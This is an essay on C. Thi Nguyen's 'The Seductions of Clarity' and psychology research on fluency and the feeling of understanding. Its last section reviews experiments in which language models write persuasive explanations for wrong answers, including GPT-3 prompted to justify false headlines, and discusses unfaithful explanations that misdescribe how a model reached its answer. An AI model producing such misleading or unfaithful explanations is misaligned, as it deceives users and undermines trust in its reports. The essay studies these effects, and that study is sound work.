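# C. Thi Nguyen's "The Seductions of Clarity" and persuasive explanations from AI

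## What does Nguyen argue in "The Seductions of Clarity"?

In the philosophy paper "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), C. Thi Nguyen of the University of Utah argues that people treat the feeling of understanding something as a sign that they have looked into it for long enough. Anyone who can produce that feeling without the understanding can therefore get them to stop looking too soon. His two main cases are conspiracy theories and the metrics that bureaucracies use.

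Nguyen does not discuss AI in the paper. His argument is still relevant to AI because language models now write explanations for a very large number of people, and an explanation can feel clear even when it is wrong.

### A feeling that ends inquiry

Nguyen uses "understanding" to mean a successful grasp of how the parts of something connect. Philosophers of science often contrast it with knowledge. A person can know many facts about an engine without seeing how they fit together. Someone who understands the engine has a mental model of it, and can use the model to predict what the engine will do or to classify a new kind of fault. Nguyen uses "clarity", or "the sense of clarity", to mean the feeling of success that usually comes with understanding. A person can have this feeling and be wrong, whereas clarity in Descartes's sense guarantees knowledge.

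Nobody has time to investigate everything that matters to them. In his 2022 address *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen listed some things he had failed to check that week: a new brand of vitamins he had bought for his children, the background of a doctor he saw at a walk-in clinic, and whether his university's updated spreadsheet still calculated grades correctly. Practical questions like these rarely have a natural end point, since one more fact could always change the answer. So people need a quick way to judge, before an investigation is complete, that they have thought enough for now. Nguyen calls such a rule of thumb a thought-terminating heuristic.

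Nguyen's central supposition is that people treat clarity as a signal to stop inquiring and confusion as a signal to continue. He claims only that clarity is a significant signal among several and that people commonly use it at present, a habit that can change. Stopping also need not mean settling the question permanently. Nguyen borrows from the philosopher Justin Dallmann the picture of a thinker working through a queue of open questions, and suggests that clarity moves a question so far down the queue that more pressing matters keep the thinker from returning to it.

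Nguyen says he is only supposing that people use a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop thinking. His closest experimental support is psychologists' work on fluency, which is how easy information feels to process. He allows that scientists may do better to ignore the feeling of understanding, as J. D. Trout has argued, but his subject is people in a hurry. He argues that the supposition would explain a range of observations from psychology, sociology and history, and he grants that such an argument can establish only a plausible hypothesis. In a 2022 address he wrote of "significant empirical evidence" that many people use clarity in this way, but he pointed mainly to the appeal of conspiracy theories and crude metrics, which the supposition was meant to explain. In the same address he falls back on the safer claim that it hardly matters whether he has identified the right heuristic, because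 limited thinkers must have some rule for when to stop, and somebody can exploit any such rule.

### How to fake understanding

If people stop inquiring once something feels clear, a manipulator who can fake that feeling can stop them before they find the flaws. Nguyen compares this to stage magic, in which the magician makes the hand doing the trick look dull and draws the audience's eyes elsewhere. Similarly, a manipulator can make a favoured doctrine feel clear and another topic feel confusing, so that people shift their attention to the confusing one.

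Nguyen calls this epistemic seduction, or getting someone to accept a belief by manipulating pleasant mental signals. He contrasts it with epistemic intimidation, which makes people afraid or uncomfortable to think otherwise. People can usually tell when they are being pressured, but seduction is harder to notice because it feels like thinking well.

Nguyen asks what genuine understanding feels like in order to identify what an imitation would have to reproduce. Part of the feeling is cognitive epiphany, the pleasure of suddenly seeing how facts fit together. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, he describes a shift in a person's whole system of thought that makes room for information the old system couldn't accommodate. Cognitive facility comes afterwards and lasts longer. It is the ease with which a person who understands a subject classifies new cases, moves between related points,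 produces explanations and communicates them to others. He adds from his own experience that facility is also pleasurable, since it feels very good to explain complicated things quickly.

Someone faking clarity therefore wants a few categories that are easy to apply and connect to one another, so that converts feel scattered facts fit together. The doctrine should then let them easily explain whatever comes up next. One advantage for the manipulator is that the imitation has to last only until people stop inquiring. Nguyen compares it to a Potemkin village, whose builder needs no houses behind the facades if visitors never try the doors.

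The larger advantage is that the imitation doesn't have to be true. A sincere researcher has to include awkward facts even though they make a theory harder to use, while a manipulator can leave them out and make the rest easy and pleasing. Nguyen says he adapted this argument from his mother, who told him when he was a child that fast food was of course more delicious than her cooking, because the people who made it didn't have to care whether it was nutritious.

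Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when the bridges fall down. People with bad theories about morality, diffuse social processes, or science that a layperson cannot check get no such obvious sign that they are wrong, so Nguyen expects manipulators to have the most success with those subjects.

### Conspiracy theories

Nguyen's first case is the echo chamber, a term he uses narrowly for a group whose members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. His example comes from Jamieson and Cappella's *Echo Chamber*, a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh and the conservative media around him. Using case studies and survey data, they concluded that Limbaugh, Fox News and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal* shielded their audience from other sources and encouraged strongly negative associations with political opponents. For example, when Senator Trent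 Lott seemed to endorse Strom Thurmond's segregationist past, Limbaugh condemned the remarks but complained of a double standard, and a broad counterattack on the mainstream media followed.

As Nguyen reads the study, Limbaugh offered listeners a world divided between the side of right and the malevolent forces trying to undermine it, with no neutral onlookers. In this worldview, a network of elites controlled the liberal media, the universities and academic science. Accepting this brings an epiphany, because it gives an easy explanation for why apparently sincere people disagree so deeply about morals, which is that there is a secret war and they are on the other side. It also brings facility, because the same explanation will cover next week's news. Nguyen finds a similar satisfaction in CNN's interviews with flat-Earth believers, one of whom said that life and the universe now felt "more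 manageable".

A heuristic gives only a default, so contrary evidence ought to reopen the question. The echo chamber's defence against this is what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, in which a speaker tells followers in advance what opponents will say. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, repeats Begby's example of the pundit Bill O'Reilly, who said in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama and immediately gave the explanation Obama would offer. If Limbaugh predicts that the liberal media will accuse him of falsifying information, and they do, his correct prediction gives his followers a reason to trust him more.

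Nguyen adds a second effect. The followers can immediately explain the accusation and connect it with many other events that the theory also explains. This exercise of cognitive facility produces more clarity, which leads them to stop inquiring again. An attack on the theory therefore leaves believers feeling that they understand the world better than before.

Butzer argues against Begby's account, but their dispute matters less here because Begby's claim concerns what followers have reason to believe after a successful prediction, whereas the second effect requires only that the dismissal come easily and feel good. The evidence about feelings is the weaker point. Jamieson and Cappella studied how these media operate and what surveys showed about their audience, but the claim that listeners felt clarity and stopped inquiring because of it is Nguyen's interpretation. The pleasures of belonging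 and moral outrage might produce much the same loyalty, and Nguyen himself names both as things a manipulator would want to add to clarity.

### Metrics

The paper's title adapts that of Sally Engle Merry's *The Seductions of Quantification*, a 2016 study of global indicators such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in a single score. Merry observed that these scores hide the complicated and subjective work of making them, and that it is very hard to get officials and the public to give them up. The historian Theodore Porter had already attributed part of the appeal of numbers to their seeming scientific. He had also pointed out that numbers are easy to use outside their original context. Readers need to know the context to use a detailed written description of a student's work, but anybody can compare, average and pass along a grade,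 because it leaves the context out. Nguyen thinks clarity helps explain why people go on to use numbers where numbers fit badly.

His example is a university where he once taught. Every year each department had to show in figures how well it had educated its students, and staff coded the results under official "Educational Learning Outcomes". When a class did well on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking, the scores its teacher entered counted as evidence that the class supported the university's outcomes for critical thinking, writing, moral reflection and mathematical reasoning. The class's outcomes supported the department's, which supported the college's, which supported the university's. The university's figures were then used as evidence that it was achieving its Core Values, such as Community and Engagement. The database passed new entries up the chain automatically, so entering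 one batch of scores changed the reported outcomes at every level.

This feels much like understanding. The teacher can see exactly how one class connects with the institution's mission, can justify a course on demand, and knows that colleagues will accept the justification because it uses the official terms. People using the database have little occasion to ask whether a multiple-choice test can measure moral reflection.

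Nguyen accepts that large organisations need metrics to run efficiently and fairly, and that a person's skill with metrics is genuine where the numbers measure something real. He worries that metrics spread beyond the jobs they suit. Grade averages and citation counts help administrators with certain tasks, but students and scholars then begin to judge their own education and work by them. Because the measure seems so clear, they do not stop to ask whether it is the right one.

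Clarity also affects whom people believe. Non-experts often judge expertise by how readily a person can explain things and give reasons. Inside a standardised system, anyone willing to use its terms can do this easily. Colleagues act on what they say, and they look expert, especially to outsiders unfamiliar with the subtler aims of teaching. A teacher who wants to report something that the categories leave out sounds muddled by comparison and faces questions that the fluent speaker doesn't. Nguyen considers this an epistemic injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a knower, and notes that the people who set the official vocabulary usually have power already.

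Nguyen gives a parallel from the courtroom in an interview (Brennan and Nguyen, *Trust, Expertise and Hostile Epistemology*). By his account, researchers found that jurors tended to trust expert witnesses who made clear, confident, unqualified statements, and had less trust in the witnesses with more expertise. He does not name the study, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

### Seduction without a seducer

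Presumably nobody devised learning outcomes to stop professors from thinking, but Nguyen's theory covers such cases because it isn't limited to manipulation. It belongs to what he calls hostile epistemology, the study of how external features, designed or accidental, exploit the weaknesses of limited thinkers. A minefield is hostile by design, while Mars is hostile to humans although nobody made it so. An excellent pastry shop is a hostile environment for a customer who is trying to eat healthily. This approach also takes some of the blame for false beliefs off the believer, whereas philosophers such as Quassim Cassam blame conspiracy theorists' beliefs on their gullibility.

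"The Seductions of Clarity" also makes the stronger claim that seducing people can be part of a metric's function. This claim rests on the philosopher A. W. Eaton's account of function in *Artifacts and Their Functions* (2020). Eaton argues that an artifact's function is what earlier examples of its kind did that led people to select and reproduce them. Her account extends Ruth Millikan's theory of biological functions and rejects the common view that an artifact's function is whatever its maker had in mind. No single inventor came up with the table fork, for example. People kept and copied the versions that were good at spearing food and carrying it to the mouth, so that is the fork's function, even if cooks often whisk eggs with one. Functions can also change. Breeders first selected the Basset Hound's long ears for trapping scent, but now maintain them largely for cuteness, which has become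 the ears' function.

Nguyen applies the idea in a footnote. If a bureaucracy creates a metric for accounting purposes, but the metric survives and other bureaucracies copy it because it is seductive, then its seductiveness is part of its function, even though nobody intended it. If administrators copy the metric only because it simplifies the accounts, then on Eaton's theory its seductiveness is a side effect, like the fork's usefulness for eggs. Telling which case applies would require the history of a particular metric, and Nguyen does not provide one.

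Nguyen gives reasons to think that seductive things can spread without anyone intending to seduce. In conversation with Brennan, he imagines two models of a subject, a nuanced one and a simple one made by someone without the right expertise. The simple one spreads faster because it is easier to pass on. In his address, he describes junk food makers who never set out to exploit anyone's weakness for sugar and salt. They try different recipes, keep whatever sells best, and end up with the same product they would have made if exploiting that weakness had been their aim.

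### Suspicion and vagueness

As a remedy, Nguyen proposes that people train themselves to distrust ideas that are too easy to accept. Deliciousness was once a decent guide to what was worth eating. Then companies began to engineer food for craving, and many people have since learned to be suspicious when a snack is a little too delicious. He calls the sense of clarity "something like cognitive sugar", and argues that people should investigate further when a theory is effortless, pleasant, and explains everything.

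The advice has drawbacks. Genuine understanding also brings epiphanies, so an excess of clarity cannot show that a theory is false. It is at most a reason to look again, and looking again uses up the time that the original heuristic saved. Manipulators will also adapt. Nguyen describes how he learned to distrust slick presentations in the style of a TED talk, then met a flood of rough-looking videos of somebody in a basement speaking into a webcam, which he is now learning to distrust too. He expects this arms race to continue indefinitely.

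Nguyen also defends talk that is openly vague. Sometimes, he writes, people "have not yet earned the right to clarity", and metaphor suits them better. He draws on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who holds that metaphors are most appropriate when people are still coming to understand something. In Nguyen's example, a speaker who does not really know what is going on with Robert says that his neurosis seems a lot like Liza's, without having identified what the two have in common. The remark suggests that the answer lies somewhere among all the things that are true of Liza. A tidy diagnosis of Robert would be easier to repeat, but it would give people no reason to keep asking about him. The vague comparison is hard to use, and Nguyen counts this in its favour because the difficulty reminds people that there is more to find out.

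## Does feeling that something is clear make people stop thinking?

Nguyen asks for more empirical work on his account, which claims that people can feel they understand something when they don't, that this feeling makes them more willing to accept it, and that the feeling leads them to stop inquiring. Psychologists have good evidence for the first claim, and good evidence that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process. There is much less evidence on whether feeling that they understand makes people stop inquiring, and the most direct experiments mostly failed to find this effect.

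### The feeling can outrun understanding

People tend to think they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, tried a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not account for the whole effect.

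Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Part of the illusion may arise because people think they are being asked about using a device, so they rate their ability to use it rather than their understanding of what happens inside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone.

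Participants presumably lowered their ratings because they tried to explain how a zipper works and got stuck. In Nguyen's cases, people don't get stuck this way. A conspiracy theory gives its followers an explanation for whatever comes up, so asking them to explain things might well make them more confident.

Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, studied the satisfaction people get from explanations. This is closer to what Nguyen means by clarity than the illusion is, since the illusion concerns what people believe before anyone has explained anything to them. In one of their studies, 396 adults each read a textbook explanation, for example of why the angle of the sun affects the seasons, and then took a short multiple-choice test. Their scores did not predict how satisfying they had found the explanation or how much they thought they had learned, but the test had only four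 questions, so it may have missed real differences in learning. When 320 other people tried to reproduce explanations from memory, those who recalled them more accurately had found them slightly more satisfying. In a further study, this held only for good explanations.

Liquin and Lombrozo also produced some of the feeling artificially. They gave people a fake assessment that supposedly predicted which explanations would teach them most, then labelled explanations "high learning" or "low learning" at random. Participants found the "high learning" ones more satisfying, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

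### Ease makes statements more believable

In a 1977 experiment, Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals." In a second session, people gave higher truth ratings to statements they had heard before than to new ones. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, attribute much of this to fluency, since repetition makes a statement easier to process. Other sources of ease have a similar effect. People more often judged "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text stood out strongly from the background, and they found aphorisms more convincing when they rhymed. Schwarz (2023) reaches the same general conclusion in a review of fluency research.

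The effect of fluency is real but modest. In one study that Reber and Unkelbach describe, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of which they had seen thirty minutes earlier. They called 58.7% of the repeated statements true, compared with the 50% expected if fluency made no difference. The statements were also trivia that the students had no other way to judge. Nguyen expects readers to doubt that anyone would abandon an important inquiry because of mere fluency, so he turns to the richer feeling of understanding.

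Research on irrelevant scientific detail comes closer to that feeling. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor asked 259 people to rate explanations of findings from six sciences on a scale from −3 to 3. About half of the participants read versions that mentioned a more basic science without explaining anything further. One explanation said that male anole lizards bob their heads at other males because they are territorial, and the altered version added that aggression is associated with testosterone. Explanations with the extra detail scored 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 without it. The quality of the explanation mattered far more, with good explanations scoring 1.76 and circular or otherwise empty ones scoring 0.53.

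Later results are mixed. Liquin and Lombrozo found the effect of irrelevant detail again, and participants' belief that the detail had taught them something relevant fully accounted for it. However, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists thought, or may be changing over time. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, had already reviewed the evidence for a related claim, that pictures of brains make people unduly credulous, and found little support for it. Nguyen's argument does not depend on either effect, but these findings are reasons not to assume that irrelevant scientific details or images reliably fool people.

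### Do people stop inquiring?

People can accept an explanation and still want to know more, so none of this shows that clarity ends inquiry. In *Inquiry, Theory-Formation, and the Phenomenology of Explanation*, Liquin and Lombrozo studied whether a satisfying explanation halts or encourages inquiry. They had 171 adults read answers to questions such as why some stars explode, then rate their curiosity about follow-up questions. The more satisfying people found an answer, the more curious they were about the follow-up questions.

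The 2022 paper found the same pattern with 184 new participants. The study of 396 adults tested the idea more closely by asking participants to rate their curiosity about a question before and after reading the answer. Liquin and Lombrozo expected, much as Nguyen would, that more satisfied readers would lose more of their curiosity about the original question. Curiosity fell by about half a standard deviation on average after people read the answer, but it fell no further among those who found the answer more satisfying. More satisfied readers were also more curious about related questions (a standardised coefficient of 0.32) and, to a lesser degree, about unrelated ones (0.17).

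Studies of children suggest the opposite. Preschoolers are less likely to repeat a question after an adult gives them an explanation than after a reply that explains nothing. Children also ask for more information when they think an answer is incomplete. To reconcile the findings, Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that getting any explanation may reduce curiosity about the question, while how satisfying a genuine explanation is may have little further effect.

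These experiments count against a simple version of Nguyen's claim, in which satisfaction ends interest in a subject. They are a weaker test of the version his argument needs, in which satisfaction stops people from checking an explanation. A Limbaugh listener who finds the theory of a liberal conspiracy satisfying may be eager to hear more about it and never ask whether it is true. Liquin and Lombrozo did not ask whether participants wanted to check an explanation, and the explanations were mostly good ones from reference books and textbooks. Participants could also say they were curious without giving up any time, whereas Nguyen's heuristic concerns how people spend limited time. A better test would present the same claim in clearer and less clear forms, give people other questions to work on, and count how often they went back to check the claim.

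Liquin and Lombrozo also conclude that satisfaction steers people towards inquiries that make them feel they are learning, whether or not they are. They cite Nguyen's paper and suggest that echo chambers might exploit this. The different danger on this view is that listeners keep inquiring, but go back to the source that made them feel they were learning. This seems to fit devoted followers of conspiracy theories better than the idea that they have stopped thinking about the subject.

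### When ease is a good guide to truth

People would be foolish to ignore fluency if fluent statements were usually true. Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on it can be justified, using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs sufficiently often. They set the standard at better than chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is:

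P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, so fluency passes the test if more than half of those statements are true. But on this assumption, fluency cannot help anyone tell which of those statements are true.

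Reber and Unkelbach also give reasons to expect true statements to be more fluent. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular error. True statements also fit together, and coherent material is easier to process. But people's existing beliefs affect fluency too. In the experiments in *Truth feels easy* (712 participants in total), people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false. The difference disappeared when they did not know whether a statement was true.

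Manipulation can change whether fluency is evidence for or against a statement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80 of every 100 statements are true, and that 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel fluent. Then 56 true statements and 8 false ones feel fluent, so a fluent statement is true with probability 56/64, or 0.875. If manipulators make 90% of the false statements feel fluent, the number of fluent false statements rises to 18, and the probability falls to 56/74, or about 0.76. This is below the 80% base rate, so fluency is now evidence against a statement. A statement that feels difficult is now true with probability 24/26, or about 0.92.

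The fluent statements would still pass Reber and Unkelbach's test, because 0.76 is well above one half. So trusting a cue could leave a person worse off even if the cue is more accurate than chance.

### Would suspicion penalise good explanations?

In the same example, a person who rejected every fluent statement after the manipulation would throw out about three true statements for each false one. Nguyen's advice to investigate further avoids this mistake, but the person would then have to investigate 74 of every 100 statements. Being suspicious of all clarity seems to take too much work. It makes more sense for important questions where errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

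People can learn such suspicion. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants trained on examples where the easy-to-read statements were false. They later judged difficult statements true more often than easy ones. The training statements were easy because they stood out against the background, but participants also came to distrust statements that were easy because they had been repeated. Someone who learns to distrust slick propaganda might similarly come to distrust a good teacher.

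Good explanations do have some advantage over empty ones, though they could lose it. Participants in the study by Hopkins and colleagues rated good explanations much higher, and Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, argue that people's imperfect sense of what is satisfying can still play an important part in learning.

### Objections from Trout, Cassam and Porter

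Trout tells scientists to ignore the feeling of understanding because biases corrupt it too easily. He wants them to test whether their model makes good predictions instead. Nguyen replies that Trout assumes thinkers have practically unlimited resources, whereas a voter has to decide by election day. Scientists may need Trout's advice as much as anyone, since *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that they too may overrate their understanding.

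Nguyen's reply seems right about hurried decisions, but people in a hurry have other ways to decide when to stop thinking. He mentions one, Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a minimum standard set in advance. Nguyen objects that many investigations have no such standard. People could often set one, for example by deciding beforehand to consult two independent sources. A manipulator could try to supply both sources, but making the material feel clear would no longer be enough. Testing predictions also has limits outside science. Limbaugh correctly predicted that the liberal media would attack him, but that is weak evidence for his theory, because they would probably have attacked him even if it were false.

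Cassam's example of a conspiracy theorist is Oliver, who thinks the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Cassam thinks Oliver believes this because he is gullible, cynical and lacking in discernment. Nguyen puts more of the blame on the environment, though he accepts that intellectual vices make people more susceptible. Psychology gives him some support, since researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in children and in both novice and expert adults. But a weakness that nearly everyone shares cannot explain why Oliver became a conspiracy theorist and his neighbour did not. Nguyen would look first at what each of them had been exposed to, while Cassam would look at their characters, and laboratory studies of the illusion cannot settle which matters more.

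Porter argues that numbers appeal to people because they seem scientific. Nguyen accepts this and adds the feeling of clarity as a second explanation. The two explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. If Porter's were the only explanation, a metric should impress a member of the public who doesn't work with it about as much as an administrator who uses it every day. If Nguyen is right, using the metric should make it more persuasive. He offers no evidence to show which prediction is correct.

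### From clarity to trust and values

Nguyen's later work on hostile epistemology focuses more on trust. In a conversation published by The Philosopher, he discusses how people who have done their due diligence can still have their trust exploited. His broader theory therefore depends less on the disputed claim that a feeling of clarity makes people stop thinking, since a person may keep inquiring carefully while relying on the wrong group for answers.

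Nguyen has also written about what he calls value capture, in which people adopt a simplified measure of something they care about and let it guide them in place of their own richer values. "The Seductions of Clarity" touches on this in its discussion of gamification, the use of points and levels to make work or education more engaging. Nguyen worries that gamification increases motivation by changing people's goals, and he thinks clarity is one important reason it works. Someone who buys a step counter to become healthier may end up caring about the number of steps. More inquiry would not necessarily help, because they could investigate carefully how to reach 10,000 steps a day without asking whether that was still the best way to become healthy.

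## Do explanations written by AI persuade people even when they are wrong?

AI explanations can persuade people of falsehoods, most clearly when someone has asked the AI to defend one. There is less evidence that they mislead people in the more common case, where a model makes its own mistake and users see the reasoning that led to it.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) cite Nguyen in warning scientists that reductive and quantitative explanations can make people feel they understand something when they don't. They point out that people prefer explanations that are simple, broad, quantitative or reductive (appealing to a more basic science), and that AI tools seem to offer scientists explanations of this kind. For example, an AI tool might condense a whole literature into a short summary, or rate a paper with a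 single quality score.

Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that scientists who use AI might have. In the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist whose AI model predicts something accurately could think they understand it better than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it reflects its developers and training data.

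This argument is about what could happen, and most of its evidence comes from other settings. For instance, people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it. The evidence that people like reductive explanations includes the study by Hopkins and colleagues, whose effect Wilson and colleagues later failed to reproduce.

### Wrong explanations and unfaithful ones

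An explanation from an AI model can be wrong about the world, or it can be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. An explanation would be unfaithful if, for example, a model multiplied two numbers correctly by its own method but then described the long multiplication taught in school. An explanation can also be faithful but wrong, if it accurately describes the model's reliance on a false premise.

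Users often don't distinguish between an AI's explanation of the world and an explanation of how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and interviewed them. Nine thought its responses explained, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT gives answers that "look like an explanation because that's what we would find most useful". The experiments below concern explanations that are wrong about the world.

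Good advice can also come with a wrong explanation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on two technical tasks, optimising compilers and tuning the settings used to train other models. On the task where the models could observe little of what determined the result, the success rate of their actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate at which their explanations were correct. On the other task, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent on both tasks. Nguyen says that engineers with a bad theory find out when their bridges fall down, but here the models' actions could succeed even when their explanations were wrong.

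### When a model makes its own mistakes

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not check the answer. They gave high school graduates eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. For each problem, participants saw an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1 and had to say whether it was correct. Four of the eight answers were correct. Participants earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

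Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. The other two groups read explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. For one group, V3 had instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the other, it gave arguments for and against the answer.

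| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half of the answers were right, it equals W / (W + R), where W is the share of wrong answers that people accepted and R is the share of right answers that they accepted. The one-sided explanation raised W by about 4 points and R by about 14, so false trust fell. By this measure, people did worst when they saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups presumably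 knew just as little and seem to have been helped by the explanations.

The paper's summary calls reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", but the figures for the reasoning trace do not support this. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. They judged about 60% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments for and against, compared with about 53% for people who saw the answer alone. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone.

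Small differences in the table mean very little. The paper also reports recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). With half of the answers right, the share of wrong answers accepted should be:

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives 53% for the answer alone and 55% for the reasoning trace, but the table lists 54% for both. Each acceptance rate is also based on only about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

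The significance tests compare every group with the one that saw arguments for and against. Compared with that group, people who saw the one-sided explanation had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017), and people who saw the answer alone judged less accurately (p = 0.032). The experiment is fair evidence that one-sided explanations mislead people more than two-sided ones do. It is weak evidence that any of the explanations misleads people more than no explanation, because no test compares the one-sided explanation, the reasoning trace or the summary with the answer alone.

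### When someone asks for a defence of a falsehood

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate deception in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 589 people. They had GPT-3, which is much older than current models, complete the sentence "This is FALSE because…" for true headlines and "This is TRUE because…" for false ones, then kept the most relevant and least repetitive results. Participants rated how true a headline was from 1 to 5, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Only some saw an explanation with the verdict.

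A false verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanations made the deception more effective, but the verdict had the larger effect in both cases.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the limits of the rating scale may explain the result. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

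People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, but this made no significant difference for true headlines. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they resist an intuitive but wrong answer, were not significantly harder to deceive. This second result fits Nguyen's view that the environment matters more than individual gullibility, but it was exploratory and relied on one measure.

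Kim and colleagues tested answers more like a chatbot's. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Had a follow-up question when it was right | Had a follow-up question when it was wrong |
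|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

When people saw an answer without an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement by 11 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones.

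The experiment by Danry and colleagues is close to Nguyen's case of a manipulator, since someone picks a falsehood and uses AI to write the argument for it. The reasoning traces are more like an environment that is hostile by accident, because R1 produced them while getting the problems wrong, without being asked to defend anything. Theta falls somewhere in between, because the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, but they say its responses were similar when they asked only the question.

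People agreed more with falsehoods in all three cases where a model had to defend a given answer, though only slightly more in two of them. They did not agree more when they read the reasoning traces. This is roughly what we would expect from Nguyen's junk food argument, since a model that only has to defend an answer can leave out whatever doesn't fit. But the traces were also long and full of second thoughts, so people may have found them harder to read. An ordinary user can get a one-sided defence by accident, by asking a chatbot why a false claim is true.

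### Did people feel they understood, and did they stop there?

Danry and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs changed, but not whether the explanations made them feel they understood or led them to stop inquiring. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating to about the same level whether Theta was right (from 2.58 to 5.52) or wrong (from 2.81 to 5.51).

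They also became much less likely to write a follow-up question, whether Theta was right or wrong. This is some of the best evidence for Nguyen's claim that explanations can end inquiry too early. It also fits Liquin and Lombrozo's suggestion that getting any explanation at all reduces curiosity about a question. However, many follow-up questions to a one-sentence answer may just have been requests for reasons, which the explanation supplied. Participants also never saw a reply to their questions.

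Clicking on a source is a more direct sign that someone is checking an answer. Participants clicked slightly less often when there was also an explanation, but the difference was not significant. Most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked on a source.

Palod and colleagues asked people whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided explanation and 56.5% of the time for the reasoning trace. But V3 wrote the one-sided explanation after seeing only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer. This looks like a clear case of people feeling that they understand something when they don't.

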